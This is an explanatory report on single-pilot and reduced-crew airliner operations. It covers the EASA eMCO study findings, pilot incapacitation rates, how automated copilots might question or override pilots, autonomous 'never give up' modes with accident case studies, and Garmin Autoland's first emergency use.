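In an emergency, a woken pilot may not follow a rule to stay out of the way until the grogginess has passed. In the A350 experiment, returning captains were supposed to watch and listen, without acting or taking part in decisions, until 15 minutes after the call. In 11 of the 18 flights they started helping sooner, and several pilots called the rule artificial. These captains had not been asleep, so helping early did no harm. On a real flight, a captain who had just woken would be taking charge when their judgement was least reliable.

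Some emergencies leave no time to recover. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. Zon and Roelen doubt that the resting pilot could wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

Fatigue may also impair the pilot left at the controls. Four of the five A320 captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several captains thought they had briefly nodded off. They had started at three in the morning after little sleep and without their usual coffee, so an ordinary flight might be less tiring. But one captain suggested that, in an emergency, a tired pilot at the controls could be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up.

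### Noticing that a pilot is ill

Pilots train to recognise when a colleague can no longer fly safely. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, recommends regular simulator practice for both obvious and subtle cases. The only measurement Zon and Roelen cite of how quickly a fellow pilot notices dates from 1971, when Harper and colleagues had pilots simulate subtle incapacitation. The other pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen use that average as the standard a machine would have to meet.

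It is not clear that any available method can reliably detect when a lone pilot is incapacitated. Cameras can track blinking and drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may defeat them. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may make no inputs for long periods. The aircraft could prompt the pilot to press a button every so often, as some trains do, but this risks false alarms and interruptions. A second pilot notices sweating, a change of colour or an odd remark, and can ask a question. *eMCO Medical Considerations* (2025), a paper on the website of the US pilots' union ALPA, likewise finds that no existing algorithm can reliably detect incapacitation in flight.

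If cabin crew checked on the pilot every 15 minutes, a collapse at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a second pilot in the next seat. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

The risk of a lone pilot becoming incapacitated already exists whenever one pilot leaves the cockpit. *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says* (Dubois) describes a Spanish investigation of a flight on which this happened, leaving the aircraft on autopilot alone for about ten minutes. The autopilot kept it flying, as eMCO would require, but could not have made any of the decisions an emergency needs.

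How often pilots become incapacitated depends heavily on what counts. Zon and Roelen put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65, but they give no unit. The most likely unit is an hour of flight. Aviation medicine has long used a "1% rule", which accepts a risk of incapacitation of up to 1% a year for a pilot who flies with another. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is:

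0.01 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The study's other final report gives a rate that seems to conflict with this, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours, citing an FAA study of US airline pilots in the 1990s. But the FAA study put the rate at 0.045 per 100,000 hours, which is 4.5 per 10 million. The corrected rate, 0.45 per million hours, is plausible for pilots of all ages if the rate for older pilots is about one per million.

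Suppose nobody else on board could fly. To keep the resulting catastrophes below one in a billion per flight hour, the usual target for system failures, automation could fail to save the aircraft in at most one case in a thousand:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Incapacitation can be subtle as well as sudden and complete. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey on incapacitation and impairment answered by 4,161 pilots. On average, they reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, roughly 2,000 times the rate for sudden collapse. The survey did not define "subtle", and many of these cases were probably tiredness. Even so, a monitor that detects only unconscious pilots would miss most of what a colleague notices.

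Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US data from 1980 to 1989, in which 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights and the other pilot landed safely every time. In charter and similar flying, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Aircraft of that period had nothing like Garmin's Autoland, which might have prevented some of those deaths.

### Recovering from surprise

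Nobody has properly tested whether automation can help a startled pilot the way a colleague does. The A350 pilots knew in advance that something would interrupt the rest period, and one said the double hydraulic failure was not a big surprise. The A320 crews did not know, but both pilots were in the cockpit by the time the engine caught fire.

More automation may even add surprises for the pilot. Zon and Roelen assume that an eMCO aircraft would steer itself away from a collision. A lone pilot busy with another task would feel the aircraft suddenly climb or dive, with nobody to ask why or to keep track of the interrupted task. Zon and Roelen call for cockpit systems that explain such manoeuvres and help the pilot resume the task, but they had no such systems to evaluate.

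### What the study did and did not establish

EASA states the result carefully. With current cockpit design as the reference, and within the limits of the research, the safety of eMCO "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" to equal that of two-pilot operations. The main obstacles were detecting incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checking and physical needs. (The last is less trivial than it sounds, since healthy pilots visit the toilet about every two hours, and the pilot flying could not leave the seat.)

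This does not show that eMCO is unsafe. To show that, the researchers would have needed evidence that accidents would become more likely with the aircraft manufacturers intend to build, which they could not test. Zon and Roelen note repeatedly that manufacturers had not provided details of their planned systems, so the researchers could not judge how well the systems would support a crew briefing or detect a sick pilot.

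The researchers did identify particular protections that a lone pilot would lose, so the result is still more than a lack of information. eMCO would be less safe if nothing replaced those protections, and those who want to remove the second pilot have to show that something would.

The gap is wider for single-pilot flights, where there is no resting pilot to wake. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that such an aircraft would have to be able to complete the flight by itself, including choosing an airport and landing there. The pilot would then be useful mainly for decisions that nobody had foreseen, and would have to make them after hours of monitoring automation that rarely required intervention.

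### What pilots and manufacturers make of it

According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), the consultations included pilots' associations, such as IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association, and manufacturers, such as Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. Both groups have an obvious interest in how many pilots an airline needs.

IFALPA called the study "a clear validation" of pilots' concerns but "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The study does support pilots' specific concerns about cross-checking and incapacitation, but it doesn't support a claim that two pilots will always be necessary. The medical argument in ALPA's *Aeromedical concerns with extended minimum crew operations* (2025) is also conditional. It holds that eMCO can go ahead only if the pilot is reliably monitored and automation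 can keep the flight safe until the resting pilot can take over.

Manufacturers argue that highly automated cockpits already let one pilot manage long stretches of cruise, and that new aircraft would make up for the second pilot's absence. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list seven design aims from a 2022 Airbus presentation, including managing drowsiness and incapacitation, simplifying the pilot's work, helping with system failures, reducing errors and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims match the study's list of problems quite closely, but Airbus had not explained how it would achieve them.

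The benefits of eMCO are uncertain too. It could let two pilots fly a long route that now needs three or four, but only if regulators allow a two-pilot crew to work for longer. Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators would, and without that change they expected little or no saving to offset the cost of new systems and training.

Research on the missing systems continues. CORDIS describes RESPONSE, an EU project on automated help for reduced crews and on autonomous systems that could take over from an incapacitated single pilot. DLR plans further experiments on sleep inertia. EASA wants the value of new cockpit technology demonstrated in normal two-pilot flying before anyone considers removing a pilot. Those flights would be a good test of an incapacitation monitor, because its output could be compared with the other pilot's observations, but they would show much less about how a pilot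 behaves after two hours alone.

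## When the pilot and the system disagree

Alves and colleagues suggest that the need for second opinions may be the main reason airliners have two pilots. An automated copilot that gives second opinions will sometimes disagree with the pilot, and sometimes the pilot will be right.

Explaining means giving the reason for something the system has or hasn't done, such as a fault that kept the speedbrakes from extending. Questioning means giving the reason for doubting a command, asking the pilot to confirm it, and then obeying. Persuading means trying to change the pilot's mind, and overriding means acting against the pilot's decision. Alves and colleagues draft a question for a pilot who asks for the speedbrakes when the aircraft is flying too fast to extend them safely. The system warns that the airspeed is too high and asks whether the pilot really wants them. Whether the pilot can then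 insist depends on who has final authority.

The right response also depends on why the two disagree. Alves and colleagues cite a study in which Bearman and colleagues examined incident reports from two-pilot crews. Some disagreements arose because the parties had different information, and others because they judged the same information differently. Differences of judgement were significantly harder to resolve. An explanation from the system can supply missing information, but it may do little to resolve a disagreement with a pilot who has drawn a different conclusion from the same data.

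### Rushby's argument for persuasion

Explainable AI is research on making the output of AI systems understandable to people. Rushby points out that it typically assumes a neutral listener, who only needs to hear the reasons. In an emergency, though, pilots are often fixed on a wrong idea, and the same reasons may not persuade them. Rushby concludes that the system needs a "theory of mind", a model of what the pilot believes. It would search that model for the false belief that explains the pilot's actions, then choose the evidence most likely to change it. Because the pilot is sometimes right, Rushby also wants the system to take advice.

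The claim that pilots are "often" fixed on a wrong idea is hard to check. Accident reports include many such pilots partly because pilots who changed their minds in time did not have accidents. The conclusion is also stronger than it needs to be, since a better instrument display might correct a false belief without any model of the pilot.

A pilot who doesn't respond to a warning may disbelieve it or may not have noticed it. Alves and colleagues describe a Boeing 737 captain practising an unfamiliar approach to Jacksonville, Florida, who accidentally changed the autopilot mode and descended about 900 feet too low while flying away from the airport. The first officer told the captain several times to stop descending and got no response. The crew corrected the descent only after an air traffic controller alerted them. The captain may have ignored the first officer or not heard. If the captain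 had not heard, a system that treated the silence as disagreement would look for a better argument when it first needed to get the captain's attention.

### Air India 855, Kegworth and Qantas 32

On 1 January 1978, Air India flight 855 left Bombay for Dubai after dark. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-237B VT-EBD, Sunday 1 January 1978*, the captain's attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is banked, still indicated a right bank when the wings were level. The captain rolled left to correct the apparent bank, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 213 people on board.

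The captain said that the indicator had "toppled", or failed. The copilot replied that the other one had toppled too, but the copilot's indicator was working and showed the steep left bank that the captain was commanding. The flight engineer tried unsuccessfully to direct the captain to other instruments.

This only partly fits Rushby's argument. The captain acted on a false belief but had already doubted the instrument behind it, and the copilot's reply made one failed instrument sound like two. A system that followed this exchange could have settled the matter by pointing to another instrument. But the crew had less than a minute. Comparing the instruments automatically would not have required a theory of mind, and Alves and colleagues note that the aircraft had enough correct attitude information to mask the captain's faulty indicator.

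On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 climbing out of London. The pilots felt heavy vibration, smelled burning, and shut down the undamaged right engine about two minutes later. The left engine failed as they approached East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft crashed near the village of Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

The official British investigation found that the pilots had reasons for their mistake. The captain associated the smoke with the right engine because of experience with the air conditioning on other aircraft. The shuddering stopped when the crew throttled back the right engine, so the wrong action appeared to have worked. They had also disconnected the autothrottle, which allowed the damaged left engine to settle down. The left engine's vibration gauge showed a very high reading, but neither pilot remembered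 noticing it.

Kegworth is a better case for a theory of mind. Once the shuddering had stopped, a pilot might have dismissed the vibration reading as a faulty gauge. An effective explanation would have had to address the pilot's own evidence by pointing out that disconnecting the autothrottle could also have stopped the shuddering. Before the shutdown, though, it might have been enough to ask why the right engine was being shut down when the left was vibrating. Later, the captain began to review the decision aloud but was interrupted by a radio call. A system could have prompted the captain to resume that review without knowing what the captain believed.

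On Qantas flight 32, the crew had information that the automation lacked. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst soon after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged the wing, fuel system and wiring. The aircraft displayed dozens of messages, and the crew spent about 50 minutes on the associated procedures, some of which called for transferring fuel to correct an imbalance. One of the pilots had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the left wing. According to Australia's official investigation, the crew decided against further transfers because they doubted that the fuel system was intact. They landed safely with all 469 people on board.

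A more persuasive system would have been more dangerous on this flight if it had pressed the crew to transfer the fuel. To use the pilots' advice, the system would have had to let them report the leak and then revise the procedure to account for it. A system that deferred to the pilot at every objection would have handled this flight well but the other two badly.

### Inferring what a pilot does not know

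A system with a theory of mind has to work out a pilot's beliefs from what the pilot says and does. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, develops a logic for doing this from the pilot's actions. Each action *a* has a safety precondition *S*(*a*), which states when the action is safe. If *K* means "the pilot knows that", one result is:

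(pilot does *a*) and not *S*(*a*) → not *K*(not *S*(*a*))

If pilots act only when they believe an action is safe, then a pilot who takes an unsafe action does not know that it is unsafe, because nobody can believe an action is safe while knowing that it isn't. It also follows that a pilot who learns that an action's safety precondition is false will not take the action.

Ahrenbach applies this to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual stall protection. The pilot flying then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach's preconditions for that input are normal control mode and matching airspeed readings. A computer could therefore infer from the input that the pilot did not know the protection was gone. Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that would make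 such inferences in flight and dim less important information until the pilot corrected the unsafe input.

The logic assumes that pilots never move a control by accident, choose the lesser of two dangers or intend harm, and that they see every logical consequence of what they know. For Air France 447, the formula implies that the pilot was unaware of any problem with the airspeed readings, yet the crew had said aloud that they had lost their speeds. The formula is therefore wrong about airspeed, though its inference about stall protection may be right. The computer also has to determine the true state of the aircraft, which is difficult when its sensors are blocked.

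Alves and colleagues checked an earlier version of the logic, by Ahrenbach and Goodloe, in a theorem prover and found that nothing in it connected an action to the fact that made the action unsafe. One could therefore use the same proof to attribute the Air India crash to the captain's not knowing whether it was Christmas Day. Ahrenbach's later version fixes this by giving each action its own precondition. Another objection from Alves and colleagues still applies. Ahrenbach and Goodloe attributed several accidents to pilots not knowing what they didn't know, but the crews of Birgenair 301 and Aeroperú 603 knew their instruments were faulty and still could not fly safely.

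Alves and colleagues prefer to model a pilot's beliefs directly. Their simplified model of Air France 447 recorded whether stall protection was on and, separately, whether the pilot believed it was. A model checker found a four-step path to a stall in which the pilot noticed that the autopilot had disconnected but still believed the protection was working. This approach is easier to follow than reasoning about knowledge of one's own knowledge, but the model is very small, and Alves and colleagues recommend neither approach yet.

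### How often an objection would be right

Even an accurate system will raise many mistaken objections if pilots are usually right. Suppose pilots are wrong in 1% of decisions, and the system objects to 95% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. (These rates are invented.) In 10,000 decisions:

| | Pilot wrong | Pilot right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System objects | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| System stays silent | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
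| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The probability that an objection is right is therefore:

95 ÷ (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

For 90% of objections to be right, the system would have to object to only about 0.1% of correct decisions, instead of 2%.

If the system overrode the pilot every time they disagreed, it would correct 95 wrong decisions and replace 198 right ones. With the five errors it missed, 203 decisions would end up wrong, about twice the 100 without the system. If it only flagged each disagreement, and the pilot then corrected 80% of the flagged mistakes and abandoned 5% of the flagged correct decisions, 24 mistakes would remain and about 10 would be added, for a total of about 34. Flagging leaves far fewer errors because the pilot can treat the disagreement as a reason to check.

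Overriding corrects 19 more errors than questioning does, but it also spoils 188 more good decisions. It is therefore worth doing only if an uncorrected error is at least about ten times as harmful as a needless override. An error in choosing between two diversion airports would rarely be that harmful.

Urgency changes the comparison because a question helps only if the pilot has time to answer it. If the pilot could correct only 10 of the 95 errors in time, and never abandoned a correct decision, overriding would be worthwhile once an error was a little over twice as harmful as a needless override. Overriding is easily worthwhile close to the ground, where an error may kill everyone and a needless climb adds a few minutes to the flight.

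Some fighter aircraft already have a system that overrides the pilot in this situation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that it had saved 13 pilots. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. It acts later than a human pilot would, and a pilot who is still diving at that point is much more likely to be in trouble than one picked at random. Waiting therefore makes an intervention far more likely to be right than in the example, where the chance was 32%.

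An emergency can have a similar effect. If pilots were wrong in 20% of decisions, 92% of the system's objections would be right. But the system may also do worse, because failures can damage its sensors or create conditions its designers didn't plan for. If it also objected to 20% of the correct decisions, only 54% of its objections would be right. On Qantas 32, even if the pilots had made many errors, that would have been a poor reason to trust the automation more.

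Alves and colleagues describe a reasonable order for urgent cases, in which the system detects the gap in the pilot's understanding, tells the pilot, and acts only if the pilot does not respond in time. If a pilot lowers the landing gear by hand, they also want the system to question the pilot before it sends an opposing command, since the pilot may have spotted a failed sensor. A pilot who is incapacitated and cannot answer is a stronger reason to override than any disagreement.

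### Trust in both directions

Pilots can trust a system too much or too little. Hobbs and Li explain that people usually begin by assuming automation is perfect, so they rely on it in situations it handles badly. A mistake then quickly erodes their trust, and frequent unnecessary alerts may lead them to turn the system off. In one study of automatic ground collision avoidance, a pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots turn it off.

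Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. In the example above, a pilot with calibrated trust would check every objection, even though two in three are wrong. That may be hard to keep up, because a pilot who has just heard five mistaken objections may dismiss the sixth.

The opposite risk arises when the system flags no problem. The pilot is then wrong only about once in 1,900 decisions, so pilots may come to think they don't need to check their own work. But the error rate is that low only if they keep checking. If they became careless and their own error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the system would miss 25 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of five.

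Recent simulator evidence on this is thin. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, tested an assistant with four professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A330. The assistant took over an incapacitated pilot's part of the checklist for an overheating engine. Before each step, the display counted down five to ten seconds, and the assistant then acted unless the remaining pilot interrupted. This design falls between questioning the pilot and overriding the pilot, because it treats silence as consent.

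The pilots wanted the assistant to stick to checklist actions and leave the larger decisions to them. They thought switching off an engine was too important to leave to the assistant alone, and the Kegworth accident supports that view. They also disliked spoken narration, mainly because it could mask other important sounds, which is a problem for a system meant to persuade a pilot by talking. Saunders and colleagues leave the effect on pilots' reliance to further research. The countdown might encourage over-reliance, since agreeing requires no effort. The larger JARVIS study in autumn 2025 also examined trust, and its results could be more informative.

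Fluent explanations could make over-reliance worse. In the AeroCopilotBench tests, several language models gave the same mistaken reasons for departing from the aircraft's handbook. A pilot who asked another model for a second opinion might get the same mistaken reason again. A system that tries to persuade the pilot should therefore show evidence the pilot can check independently, such as the readings from both engines.

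The system also has to be able to tell how far to rely on the pilot. A system that treated every departure from procedure as an error would have resisted the Qantas crew, while one that always deferred to the pilots would have helped shut down the wrong engine at Kegworth. Alves and colleagues found much research on helping people understand machines, but almost none on making machines aware of their human partners' state.

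### Recording disagreements and comparing procedures

Alves and colleagues propose that pilots should be able to explicitly record when they disagree with the system, as well as override it. Engineers would use these records to improve the system and the rules of safe flight it is checked against. With records from many flights, they could also replace the invented 2% with a measured rate of mistaken objections.

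A registered disagreement does not show whether the pilot or the system was right, so reviewers would have to compare it with the flight data. The records would leave out errors that both the pilot and the system missed, and cases where the pilot wrongly gave in to the system. Reviewers could find some of these by examining a sample of flights without recorded disagreements. Pilots would probably register fewer disagreements if they expected their employer to use the records against them.

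Sometimes the pilot and the system disagree because they are using different versions of a procedure. An airline might revise a checklist to save fuel, or a regulator might require a safety change. The system may have the new version before the pilot has been briefed on it, or the pilot may know about a change that nobody has loaded into the system.

Alves and colleagues want the system to recognise such discrepancies from the pilot's actions and point them out. They leave open whether it should ever switch back to the older version to suit the pilot. For a change that only saves fuel, following the pilot's version may be least disruptive. For a safety change, the system should tell the pilot what is new, but the pilot has to trust that the system's copy is current.

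Much of this can be settled before departure. One of the knowledge checks that Alves and colleagues suggest has the pilot and the system each confirm at start-up that the software and navigation database are current. If the check also covered procedures, the pilot could review any changes to them at the gate. If a discrepancy still appeared in flight, the system could give the date of its version and the step that had changed, so the pilot would know that the disagreement was about the document, not the state of the aircraft.

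## Continuing to fly when conditions exceed what was certified

Alves and colleagues also consider flights where no procedure fits, because the instruments contradict one another or the damage goes beyond anything the manufacturer planned for. Current automation disconnects at that point, but they argue that a system replacing a pilot must keep flying, a duty they call "never give up" (NGU).

### What the duty requires

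Aircraft already survive many failures through redundancy and graceful degradation. Redundancy means carrying spare equipment, so a function continues when one unit fails. Graceful degradation means falling back to a simpler function, as when a fly-by-wire aircraft loses its stall protection but still responds to the stick. Designers plan and test both in advance. NGU applies when the spares and the planned fallbacks have run out.

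NGU also differs from full autonomy. An NGU system might do only one thing, such as hold the aircraft level for ten minutes while the pilot fights a fire. An aircraft that needs no pilot in normal operation could still have no response to an unforeseen failure.

The argument for NGU is that disconnecting is safe only if someone can take over, and a lone pilot may be fighting that fire, tracing a fault or unconscious. The automation therefore has to keep flying, even if nobody could certify its actions as safe. Rushby adds that today's automation hands over "without warning", unlike a human pilot.

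The argument is weaker if a capable pilot is probably available. Suppose a pilot who took over would save the aircraft 95% of the time, a pilot is free to take over 90% of the time, and the automation alone would save it 70% of the time. (These figures are invented.) Disconnecting then gives:

0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

That beats the automation's 70%. But the automation can also keep flying until a pilot accepts control, which gives:

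0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.70 ≈ 93%

So the duty is easiest to defend as a rule against the automation disengaging before someone else has control. Even then, the automation may hide the problem. An autopilot that keeps correcting for ice on one wing can conceal how little control is left until it reaches its limit, and the pilot then takes over an aircraft that is almost out of control.

### Air France 447: working controls, missing information

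On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice then blocked the airspeed probes, and the aircraft lost its autopilot, autothrust and stall protection.

The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute. The pilot flying kept the nose high for most of the descent, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard. The French investigation found that the icing had disturbed the airspeed readings for only about a minute.

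Alves and colleagues explain that an aircraft at that height has little margin between flying so slowly that it stalls and so fast that it begins to shake. Without airspeed data, pilots are supposed to hold pitch (the angle of the nose) and thrust constant, because at a given weight and altitude this produces a steady speed. Flight 447 had been in steady cruise moments earlier, so holding both would have kept it near its previous speed while the ice cleared, and would almost certainly have prevented the climb that led to the stall. Other Airbus crews had already come through similar icing safely.

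Holding pitch and thrust would not have been enough. The aircraft rolled to the right when the autopilot disconnected, so something also had to keep the wings level. In turbulence, the speed could have drifted without anyone noticing. The method also had to start at once, because holding a high pitch after the stall would have kept the aircraft stalled.

Alves and colleagues suggest that automation might do slightly better by combining old airspeed data with current groundspeed:

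airspeed ≈ groundspeed + last measured headwind

Suppose the aircraft was flying at 470 knots into a 20-knot headwind, so its groundspeed was 450 knots. If the groundspeed falls to 435, either the aircraft has slowed by 15 knots or the headwind has strengthened by 15. The formula gives the same result in both cases, and winds can change quickly near storms.

A better source was still working. Vanes on the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. In steady flight the wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight, so the angle of attack gives an estimate of airspeed:

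*V* = √(2*W* ÷ (ρ*S* *C*))

Here *W* is the weight, ρ the air density, *S* the wing area, and *C* the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack. Airbus sells a backup speed display that works on this principle.

Rushby's claim that there was "no truly safe way to fly" flight 447 is therefore too strong as a general statement about flight without airspeed probes. Engineers could develop and test a method based on angle of attack as a planned fallback instead of a last resort. But they would have to check when the computers reject angle-of-attack data. When the measured airspeed on flight 447 fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

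### United 232: good information, no controls

On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and the pilots could no longer move any control surface. They had no procedure for this because the manufacturer had considered it practically impossible.

They steered with the two remaining engines, and an instructor pilot who had been travelling as a passenger worked the throttles. After 44 minutes they reached the airport at Sioux City. The aircraft touched down with one wing low at about 215 knots, far above normal landing speed, and broke up. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

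Adding thrust on both sides makes an aircraft climb, and reducing it makes the aircraft descend. Adding thrust on one side swings the nose towards the other side, and the aircraft then banks. The main difficulty is a slow oscillation called the phugoid, in which the aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed. For a speed *V* and gravitational acceleration *g*, its period is roughly:

*T* ≈ π√2 × *V* ÷ *g*

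At 215 knots, or 111 metres per second, one cycle takes about 50 seconds. Engines take several seconds to respond, so a pilot who adds thrust only once the aircraft starts sinking is late and may make the next swing larger. The NTSB had pilots attempt the landing in a simulator and concluded that reaching a chosen runway at a suitable speed was largely a matter of chance.

NASA engineers then had a computer control the engines. The pilot chose a flight path and heading, and the computer adjusted the thrust to follow them and damp the oscillation. Test pilots landed an F-15 fighter this way in 1993 and an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, in 1995. Both aircraft were undamaged, while the damage to United 232 made it pull constantly to the right.

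Alves and colleagues say that an IA system could use an adaptive controller, which adjusts itself to how the aircraft responds, but that nobody could certify it as safe. The NASA landings suggest that part of this problem is easier to solve. A maker could test landings with no hydraulic power on an otherwise intact aircraft, and perhaps certify a system for that condition, but could not test every pattern of damage that a broken engine might cause.

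### Whether to relax certification for these modes

Alves and colleagues propose reducing the certification requirements for NGU situations, arguing that an imperfect attempt to handle them is better than none. When an aircraft enters an NGU mode, controllers should treat it as if a pilot had declared an emergency, and the system should abandon the planned flight and try to land as soon as possible.

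They see two complications. One is that designers could use NGU to avoid certifying difficult cases. Alves and colleagues name this problem but don't offer a rule to prevent it. A possible rule is that the maker may not count on an uncertified mode when showing that the aircraft is safe enough. Suppose a condition occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and the NGU mode fails in one case in ten:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

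That is a thousand times the usual limit for a catastrophe. Under this rule, the maker would have to make the condition rarer or provide a certified way to handle it. Air France 447 would then be a poor example of when to relax certification, because probe icing had happened repeatedly and pilots already had a procedure for it. United 232 would be a better example. However, makers would have less reason to build an NGU mode if they got no credit for it.

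The other complication is that the mode might engage when nothing is wrong, or when the certified automation could still cope. Even a rare mistake of this kind could outweigh the benefit:

| | How often it happens | Effect | Aircraft per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode engages when needed | Once in 100 million hours | Saves 9 in 10 | 9 saved |
| Mode engages wrongly | Once in a million hours | Destroys 1 in 50 | 20 lost |

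(These figures are also invented.) Alves and colleagues reply that an independent monitor, checking the aircraft's behaviour against rules of safe flight, could guard against the mode engaging when it shouldn't. This is plausible when the sensors are working. In a real NGU situation, the monitor may be using the same bad data, and an aircraft in trouble may already be violating those rules. The logic that engages the mode therefore needs full certification, even if the flying that follows can't be fully certified.

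### Garmin Autoland

The nearest approved system is Garmin Autoland, which lands a light aircraft or small business aircraft when the pilot can't. Regulators first certified it in May 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). The Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop, gained US and European approval for it in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

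*Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), from the British Civil Aviation Authority, describes a system that anyone on board can start by pressing a button. The system also starts automatically if the pilot is inactive for too long or if unstable flight has required automatic levelling for some time. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate mode first brings the aircraft down, by default to 15,000 feet, and Autoland then takes over unless someone has cancelled the descent. When Autoland starts automatically, it waits two minutes for someone to cancel before it takes control, and a pilot can disconnect it at any time afterwards.

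Autoland looks for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. It ranks them on factors such as runway length, fuel, terrain and weather. The airport it chooses must have a published satellite-guided approach. It is unlikely to choose a government airfield or an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. Recent versions of the software can read notices of airport closures, but older ones may select a closed runway.

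The system sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday call. It then announces the aircraft's position, destination, runway and expected landing time. Near the airport, it repeats the message every 90 seconds. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the runway, shuts down the engines on some aircraft types, and announces that the runway is blocked.

These broadcasts go only one way. Franklin's EASA article *Emergency Autoland* (2021) explains that the system can't act on controllers' instructions. It can't detect other aircraft, doesn't follow collision-avoidance commands, and won't abandon a landing if something is on the runway. The passengers depend on controllers and other pilots to keep the aircraft's path clear.

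Such limits are tolerable because the usual alternative is an aircraft that nobody can fly. If Autoland landed safely nine times out of ten, it would save most people who would otherwise die when the only pilot collapsed, but using it for every landing would mean about one failed landing in every ten flights. Airports also can't clear other traffic for every arrival. A Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for routine automated landings would be "much tougher" to get certified.

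Unlike NGU, Autoland is meant for an aircraft that mostly works but whose pilot is incapacitated. Franklin warns that it may not function after mechanical trouble, fuel exhaustion or a failure of the Garmin avionics. It does not assure a safe landing after failures like those on Air France 447 and United 232. But a lone pilot could collapse on an aircraft that has also lost its airspeed data, and a replacement for the second pilot would have to handle both problems.

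### The first emergency landing by Autoland

Autoland's first complete use in an emergency was on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and that the system flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed.

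Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the pilots chose to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and faced an "all-or-nothing" choice about using it. They monitored the system and were ready to take over. Franklin had written that pilots who are fully capable of landing should not use Autoland. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes Autoland as also intended to help in emergencies other than incapacitation.

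Autoland nevertheless broadcast "pilot incapacitation" to controllers. Another pilot nearby heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. The tower controller said the King Air had no radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and told other aircraft to wait because the airport was closed. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating, according to FlightGlobal.

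The landing showed that the whole sequence can work outside a test flight, in difficult conditions, but not how the system performs when nobody on board can intervene. One success also cannot establish a success rate, because even a system that works only 5% of the time could succeed on its first attempt. In October 2026, Daleo still counted only one recorded activation.

The flight also shows how far Autoland is from being a copilot. Two conscious pilots with an unexplained failure could have used a colleague to fly while they investigated and talked to controllers. Alves and colleagues suggest that an IA system might give this kind of help by holding the aircraft straight and level during troubleshooting. Autoland did not detect that the pilots were awake, which a copilot would have noticed. It took over the whole job, including the choice of airport, and limited how the pilots could communicate.

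### Sharing control after a severe fault

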